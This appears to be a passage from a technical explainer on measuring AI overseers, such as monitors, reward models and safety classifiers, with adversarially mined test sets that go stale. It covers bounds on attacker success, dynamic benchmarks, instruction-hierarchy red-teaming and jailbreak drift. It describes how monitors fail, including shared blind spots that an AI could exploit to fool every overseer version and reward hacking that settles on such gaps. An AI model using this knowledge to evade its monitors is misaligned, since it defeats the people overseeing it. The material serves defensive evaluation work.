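If n independent attempts all fail, the 3/n bound applies only to that attacker's success rate q against that version of the overseer. Suppose one attacker chooses among 1,000 tricks, none of which works, while a stronger one knows a different trick that works half the time. Even a million failures by the first attacker would give the tester no information about the second attacker's success rate.

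A weaker attacker's failures also bound a stronger attacker's success probability if the tester can limit how much the two differ. If the stronger attacker is never more than c times as likely as the weaker one to make any particular attempt, its success probability is at most c times as high. An attacker that generates N outputs and submits the best one meets this condition with c = N. So if 30,000 failures by a model bound its success probability q at about 1 in 10,000, they also bound the success probability of the best of 100 outputs from the same model at about 1 in 100. Training the attacker doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it can make a previously negligible output common.

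### Three rounds of collection

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies what repeated rounds can achieve in principle. Its theorems concern models that developers train on the collected cases, so they apply to overseers retrained every round. They apply mostly indirectly to sets used only for testing. Theory about testing addresses other questions. For example, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies how large a fixed set must be to give accurate scores over many submissions.

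In each round, developers train a model on the current data. Annotators then find every case the model gets wrong, in the proportions in which these cases naturally occur. The organisers mix these errors, in equal parts, with the original data and the errors from each earlier round, and train the next model on the mixture. The final classifier is a majority vote of the models from all the rounds.

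Shirali and colleagues assume that a perfect classifier exists, that data are unlimited, and that in every round developers can train a model with an error rate of at most e on the current mixture. They also make the very generous assumption that the annotators succeed. The aim is to get the final error rate on real cases well below e.

If e were zero, three rounds would be enough to make the majority vote always correct. Each model would be right on every example an earlier model got wrong, so at most one of the three could be wrong on any example.

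With e above zero, the models can share some mistakes, but not many. Suppose the original data match real cases. The first model errs on at most a share e of them. The second trains on a mixture of half original data and half the first model's errors. Its error rate on the whole mixture is at most e, so its error rate on either half is at most 2e. By the same reasoning, the third model errs on at most 3e of the original data and of each earlier model's errors.

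The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong. The first and second are both wrong on at most e × 2e = 2e² of cases, the first and third on at most e × 3e = 3e², and the second and third on at most 2e × 3e = 6e². The vote is therefore wrong on at most 11e² of cases.

The final error rate is therefore of order e². With e = 0.05, e² is 0.0025, but the constant factor raises the proven bound to 0.0275, a little over half the 0.05 that the first model already achieves. If the original data don't match real cases, the bound rises further, by 8e times a measure of the distance between the two.

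The vote is accurate because each model has trained on its predecessors' errors, so a panel of similar models without this training wouldn't have the same guarantee. Even correctly labeled extra data can reduce accuracy if an adversary chooses it. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) shows that some voting methods that are optimal on ordinary data can become suboptimal when an adversary adds a few such examples.

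### Why more rounds need not help

Shirali and colleagues also prove that more rounds can't guarantee an error rate below e²/8, which is about 0.0003 when e is 0.05. They do this by constructing a sequence of models that all get the same small core of cases wrong.

With e = 0.05, each model in the construction errs on 1.25% of all cases. The core, which every model gets wrong, makes up 2.5% of those errors, and the remaining errors differ from model to model. Annotators find the core every time, but it is such a small part of each batch that the next model can get all of it wrong and still meet its 5% target. The construction can continue for any number of rounds, and the models' vote is always wrong on the core, however the rounds or votes are weighted.

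This is a worst case, and other sequences of models may keep improving. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says only that progress can stall after a few iterations. The 20-round experiment on ten paragraphs doesn't contradict the theorem. Its best model still got about 16% of claims wrong, and 11e² doesn't guarantee any improvement once e is above about 9%.

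A shared core of errors would be dangerous in an overseer, because an AI that learned to exploit it could fool every version. A tester could find the core by saving old cases and rerunning them on each new version. In a random sample of 100 errors from any one round of the construction, two or three would belong to the core, and later versions would keep getting them wrong.

Developers could then give extra weight to the cases the combined model still gets wrong. Shirali and colleagues show that such a method, based on an older technique called boosting, drives the error rate towards zero in theory. They consider it impractical because it requires drawing cases from the real distribution and calculating weights over every possible case.

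They also analyse a nested design. Organisers run three rounds and combine the three models by vote into one. They add its errors to the starting data for another three rounds, then add the errors of both combined models to the data for a final three. A vote of the three combined models gives the answer. The error rate is of order e³, although the researchers had hoped for e⁴. The table shows the guaranteed maximum error rate when the original data match real cases.

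| Error rate e in each round | Three rounds (11e²) | Nine nested rounds (543e³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0275 | 0.068 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.00054 |
| 0.001 | 0.000011 | 0.00000054 |

At e = 0.05, the nested design's bound is higher than e, so it guarantees nothing useful. Its guarantee is better than that of three rounds only when e is below about 0.02. The nine rounds also have to run one after another, because annotators working on separate runs might find the same errors.

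### How mislabelled cases fill the set

The results so far assume that every label is correct. Shirali and colleagues also consider the case where some labels are random, as might happen when annotators disagree.

Suppose 10% of cases have random labels and e is 0.01. No model can predict a random label, so the first model will disagree with half of them, producing apparent errors on 5% of all cases. Its errors on properly labelled cases make up at most another 1% of all cases. If annotators collect every apparent error, at least five sixths of the cases they collect will have random labels.

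After the organisers mix these errors in equal parts with the original data, cases with random labels make up at least 47% of the new training set, up from 10%. The theorem shows that their share stays substantial for a number of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by e. Models trained on this data may do unexpectedly badly on ordinary cases.

This result applies to testing more directly than the others do, because the five sixths describes the mined errors before anyone trains on them.

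Berrada and colleagues met the same problem in practice. One of their methods failed on a standard set of film-review sentences, so they checked 45 sentences to whose official label the target model gave a probability below 0.7%, and found that 75% of these labels were wrong. In a wider group of 136 surprising cases, 67% were wrong, and the method worked once they removed that group. The selection had also worked with the bad labels included when a smaller, less accurate model guided it, perhaps because that model was worse at singling them out.

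### Simulated rounds on two datasets

To test whether stalling happens outside a specially constructed example, Shirali and colleagues simulated the three-step loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 examples from the inference dataset SNLI. They first trained a model on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so that a perfect classifier was sure to exist. In each round they trained a new model from a different random start, then gave more weight to the examples it got wrong.

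They ran the process 100 times on the photographs and 50 times on the text. In both cases, the average error rate of the majority vote levelled off above zero, although zero was achievable. On the photographs, runs that were doing well tended to stay ahead, and extra rounds did little to improve those doing badly.

The researchers also measured how closely the early models in each run resembled their worst case, by checking whether the mistakes that pairs of models shared were also mistakes of the vote. On the photographs, this measure at round 4 correlated at 0.46 with the error rate at round 25. On the text, the measure at round 6 correlated at 0.68 with the final error rate. The vote's error rate at those early rounds did not significantly predict its final error rate. Developers deciding whether to run more rounds may therefore learn more from the overlap between successive models' errors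 than from the current error rate.

The simulations used very small models, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and had no human attackers to invent new examples.

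## How fixed adversarial sets go stale once overseers are tuned on them

Testers who mine test sets over repeated rounds accumulate old sets, which they can reuse for years. Over that time, an overseer's score on an old set often improves more than its resistance to new attacks. Staleness is the gap between the overseer's error rate on the old set and its error rate on a new set that attackers mined with equal effort.

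To measure this gap, a tester has to save every attempt, not only the successful ones. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in January and the overseer errs on 100 of them. By December, it errs on only 20 of the same 1,000. A new team with the same time, pay and tools then makes another 1,000 attempts. If the overseer errs on 80 of those, its error rate is 8% on the new attempts and 2% on the old ones, so staleness is six percentage points. If it errs on only 20, the improvement was real and the old set is not stale.

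### Four causes of staleness

A fixed test set goes stale most directly when developers train an overseer on it or on close copies of its cases. They often do this because training on mined failures can repair an overseer. But the overseer may learn only those cases, or the habits of the people who wrote them. Developers can also train on the set by accident, because public test sets end up in the text they collect from the web.

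Developers can tune on a set without training on it, by building many versions of an overseer and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose 50 versions each have a true accuracy of 80%. On a set of 1,000 cases, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If they err independently, the best will score nearly 83%, although it is no better than the rest.

A set goes stale as models become more capable in general, even if nobody has used it. A mined set contains the errors of one older model. A more capable model avoids many of them but still makes errors of its own, and attackers will look for those instead.

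A fixed set can also go stale without anyone using it, if attackers move to new methods. Their methods change continually when the attacker is another AI training against the overseer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how overseers and the models they judge adapt to each other during training, and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

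A tester can partly tell these causes apart by hiding some cases from the original collection and comparing three error rates over time.

| Cause | Errors on the public cases | Errors on the hidden cases | Errors on a fresh set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the public cases | Fall sharply | Fall less | Change little |
| Choosing versions by their score | Fall slightly | Change little | Change little |
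| General gains in capability | Fall | Fall by a similar amount | Fall less |
| New attack methods | Stay the same | Stay the same | Rise |

In practice, several causes usually act at once, so the pattern is seldom this clean.

### What training on one round of Adversarial NLI did for the others

Adversarial NLI is a good example because Nie and colleagues added the training data one round at a time and tested the model on all three rounds at each step. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, and guessing would get about 33%.

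| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds | Items by test-only writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 50.5 | 46.3 |

Adding the round 1 data to BERT's training set raised its score from 0.0 to 44.2 on round 1, but only from 28.9 to 32.6 on round 2 and from 28.8 to 29.3 on round 3. A developer who looked only at round 1 would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was still no better than guessing on the later rounds. BERT's round 3 score hardly moved until the training data included round 3 examples, and then it rose by 12.7 points.

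The jump from zero exaggerates the effect because the round 1 test set contains only examples that this copy of BERT got wrong. Almost any change to the model would have raised that score, perhaps even retraining it on the same data from a different random start.

RoBERTa gives a fairer estimate, since writers did not mine round 1 against it. Training on the same round 1 data raised its round 1 score from 54.0 to 68.7, a gain of about 15 points instead of 44. Its round 3 score went from 22.4 to 22.0, so the round 1 data still did not help on round 3.

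Writers composed the examples in Rounds 2 and 3 to fool RoBERTa, so these rounds are not strictly fresh sets for BERT either. BERT's scores on them indicate whether training on old attacks helped with newer ones, but not how easily people could have fooled the retrained BERT.

For RoBERTa, the fooling rate gives a rough estimate of staleness. Adding the round 2 data to the training set raised the model's score on round 2 from 19.3 to 44.3, cutting errors by 31%. When writers attacked the retrained model on Wikipedia passages, the fooling rate was only 14% lower than in the previous round. By this comparison, the frozen set made the improvement look about twice as large as it was, although part of the 31% again comes from selecting the set for the target model's own errors.

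The last column of the table concerns the writers' habits. Before BERT had trained on any Adversarial NLI data, it did equally well on the full test set and on items by writers who contributed only to the test set. After training on three rounds of the data, it did about four points worse on those writers' items than on the full set. So roughly a seventh of its total gain did not carry over to unfamiliar writers, even though they had worked on the same task against the same models.

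### Sets that go stale as models improve

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of expert knowledge, created because earlier tests had become too easy for leading models. These models scored over 90% on MMLU, an exam benchmark that had once been challenging. Academics and other specialists wrote the questions. The organisers tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two stages.

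Leading models did poorly on the finished exam partly because of this screening, which could only use the models available at the time. A later model that can answer more of the questions will score higher even if its developers have never used the exam.

BERT's gain on round 1 came from training on round 1 examples and was mostly limited to that round. A general gain in capability would raise scores on many tests. Phan and colleagues published 2,500 questions but kept a private set to check for overfitting. If a model scored much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it had trained on the public ones. If a later model scored equally high on both, that would point to general gains, but the set would be stale in either case.

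An unchanging overseer can also get worse because attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from 2023, including attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training. Over the next nine months, the share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A frozen test set from the first month would still have shown 0.2%. At a stricter setting, retraining the detector every week on recent prompts, with its own verdicts as labels, cut its misses from 4% to 0.3%. Piet and colleagues warn that this works only if attacks change gradually, because a detector can't correctly label a kind of attack it doesn't recognise.

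### Fixed attacks and people who adapt

OpenAI tested one model against both fixed attacks and people who could revise their attacks. For *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to respect an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take priority. For example, if a company deploys a model and tells it to keep a PIN secret, the model should refuse a user who asks for it. During training, an attacker model tried several messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them before submitting one, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved.

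Across 16 benchmarks, most of them fixed, the model's average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of fixed attacks hidden in an agent's tool results, its score rose from 44% to 100%, which left no room to measure further progress.

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models, refining each attack until it worked or they gave up. The table gives results for the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with an output monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each response for violations, which makes it an overseer.

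| | Original | Trained | Trained, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Mean attempts per task | 33 | 52 | 43 |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The training worked, since people succeeded on about a third as many tasks despite making more attempts. But a model with a perfect score on one fixed set still failed on more than one task in nine when people could adapt. The perfect score came from a different kind of task, so the difference doesn't measure staleness alone.

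The monitor looked much less useful on fixed attacks, where adding safeguards of this kind to the trained model brought little extra robustness and a larger loss of capability. Some of these safeguards made robustness worse. Human attackers succeeded in 31 of 265 tasks without the monitor and 19 of 268 with it, which suggests that it stopped a substantial share of the remaining attacks, although the difference could be due to chance. An automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning also made slower progress against the monitor. Developers who relied on the fixed tests might have discarded an overseer that helps against attackers who adapt.

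*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar, more general problem. Defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Reward models and a popular public test

RewardBench provides the most evidence about how overseers perform on a public test. Developers have competed on it for years, though it is an ordinary test rather than an adversarially mined one. In each item, a reward model must score a good response above a bad one.

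*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. Overall, models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to score higher on the newer tests. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the newer tests improved in some cases and worsened or stayed the same in others.

The table compares two specialised reward models with two general language models used as judges. The last column gives each model's average score on six newer tests for which Liu and colleagues report results for all four.

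| Model | RewardBench | Average on six newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 68.5 |

The ranking on the newer tests is almost the reverse of the one on RewardBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last on RewardBench, nearly 11 points behind the leader, but had the best average on the newer tests.

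Direct copying seems to explain only part of this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork, a Chinese AI company, removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts, leaving about 80,000. The smaller Skywork model in the table was trained on the cleaned data but still scored 93.1% on RewardBench and only 62.9% on JudgeBench, where guessing gets 50%.

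Choosing models by their scores may matter more, and it can happen across a whole field as well as inside one company. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. If everyone copies a leaderboard's top model, the field gets tuned to that leaderboard even if no developer trains on the test.

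*RewardBench 2*, the successor to *RewardBench*, has mostly unseen prompts, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a model must now rank the good response above three bad ones instead of one. A model that wrongly prefers each bad response at most 5% of the time will fail at most 15% of items, so the format alone could lower a score from 95% to 85% at worst. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fell to 72.5%, and harder prompts or tuning on the old test must account for the rest of its drop.

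The researchers also trained their own reward models to analyse a greater variety. Scores on the two versions correlated more strongly among these models than among those released by other developers. They suggest that some released models had become specialised to the first version, RewardBench. By then, it was no longer useful for ranking the best reward models anyway. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes it as "no longer relevant" for these models, some of which scored above 95%. On JudgeBench, the best score by a reward model was 64.3%.

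Safety classifiers have shown even larger drops, but these are harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers on published prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while one of IBM's classifiers fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. But harmful prompts in the published sets tended to be explicit, while the new ones disguised the same aims as business or research requests. The new prompts would probably be harder even for a classifier that had never seen the published ones. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that another classifier scored perfectly on a set that overlapped with public data and zero on an unseen set, but those sets may also test different things.

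### Why a larger frozen set does not help

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, give a mathematical bound on how misleading a frozen set can become. They tested whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive are flawed, but the bound applies to any score between 0 and 1. Let n be the number of cases in the set and ε the largest error in the estimate that the tester will tolerate. Let Δ be the drift, meaning the largest difference so far between the model's true average score on current cases and on cases from the original source. Then

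P(the frozen estimate is off by more than ε at some point) ≤ 2 × exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

If Δ is larger than ε, the bracket counts as zero.

Suppose the tester has 2,000 cases and tolerates an error of five percentage points. With no drift, the bound is about 0.009%. With three points of drift, it rises to 40%. With five points of drift, it is 200%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%, and even two million cases would not lower it.

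Enlarging a frozen set gives a more precise estimate of how well the overseer handles the old cases, but it does not reduce the drift between those cases and current ones.

When testers draw new cases every round, the formula has no drift term. With 2,000 fresh cases in each of 12 rounds, the chance that any of the 12 estimates is off by more than five percentage points is at most about 0.11%. This guarantee assumes that the cases are independent draws from what the overseer currently faces, so it doesn't cover mined cases, which aren't drawn that way.

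Muhamed and colleagues also count memorised test items as drift, but the formula fits that problem less well because it assumes that the overseer has not seen the sampled cases. If the overseer has trained on them, its score overestimates its performance even on other cases from the original source.

A larger test set does help when developers use it only to choose between versions. In the earlier example with 50 equally good versions, a set of 10,000 cases would reduce the advantage the winner gets by chance from nearly three points to about one.

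Larger sets also tend to keep their value for ranking models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that those with more items were less saturated, meaning they could still separate the best models. This is partly built into the paper's measure of saturation, which compares the gap between the top models with a margin of error that shrinks as a test grows. The finding is consistent with the bound, because a large old set can rank overseers precisely on attacks that nobody uses any more.

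### Keeping a test set current

Hiding the cases is the simplest protection. It prevents direct training on them, but general gains in capability or new attack methods can still make them stale. Developers can also learn from hidden cases indirectly, by using each score they receive to choose between versions. An organiser can limit this by restricting how often each developer may submit an overseer.

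There is little evidence that hiding test cases keeps a test useful. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes, hidden subsets that rotate, and rules set in advance for when to retire a test. They also note that saturation can be good news if the test was sound and models have mastered the task.

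Test set scores are easier to interpret when each version of the set is dated. If developers finished training an overseer before a set existed, they can't have trained it on that set. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends tracking models over time with the versions fixed and recorded. For an overseer, that record should cover the model, its instructions and the test set, because a change to any of them can change the score.

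Only fresh mining can reveal what the overseer gets wrong now. A separate team should do it, since people who have just repaired an overseer tend to think of attacks like those they repaired it against. Models have a comparable bias. In one *RefusalBench* dataset, models that wrote test cases and checked one another's work approved 91.0% of their own cases but only 82.1% of other models'.

Muhamed and colleagues made fresh cases cheaply by giving models 176 written instructions for introducing a flaw, such as a contradiction between two figures. They kept a case only if every checking model approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from one dataset and 88.3% of a sample from the other. But the instructions are fixed and public, so developers could use them to generate thousands of training cases. New test cases made from the same instructions would then go stale much as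 a fixed set does.

Human attackers can invent new methods, but testers need to keep the attackers' effort steady between rounds. For each model and type of task, Guo and colleagues put $30 per assigned person into a shared bounty, usually $510 in total, which the successful attackers split. Each of them therefore earned more when few succeeded, which encouraged attackers to keep trying when the model was hard to fool and discouraged them from sharing their methods. Testers who repeat such an exercise should still report the number of attempts and the time spent.

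How often to mine new adversarial examples depends on how quickly the overseer and its inputs change. It makes sense to mine again after each retraining, and more often while another AI is training against the overseer. For an overseer whose inputs hardly change, an occasional round may be enough.

### Comparing overseers over time

One objection is that nobody can measure progress if the test keeps changing. Suppose last year's overseer erred on 30% of last year's set, and this year's errs on 15% of that set but 40% of a fresh one. These results seem to conflict, and the 40% could mean that the overseer got worse or that the attackers got better.

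The tester can settle this by running last year's overseer on the fresh set too. If it errs on 60%, the new overseer is better on both sets and the attackers have also improved. As with any two overseers, the comparison is fair only if attackers mined equal numbers of cases against both. Developers also need to keep old versions working.

Testers can compare overseers over longer periods by keeping a stable core, a small hidden set that never changes and that developers never use for training or for choosing between versions. They can run it on every release alongside the fresh cases, so that overseers from different years are tested on identical items. The core will still go stale as models improve and attackers move on, so its score measures progress on an old problem rather than the current risk.

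An update that fixes one weakness can bring back another, and rerunning old public sets is an easy way to catch this. BERT kept what it had learned from round 1 of Adversarial NLI, scoring 57.3 on that round before training on more than 100,000 examples from round 3 and 57.2 after. Its accuracy on MNLI, the older ordinary dataset, fell from 86.7% to 85.6% over the three rounds, a small loss that testing on the mined sets alone would not have revealed.

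Once developers have trained an overseer on a fixed adversarial set, a high score on that set reveals little about how the overseer will handle new attacks. The old cases are still useful for pre-release checks, because an overseer that fails a case it has already trained on has a fault that developers should fix before release.
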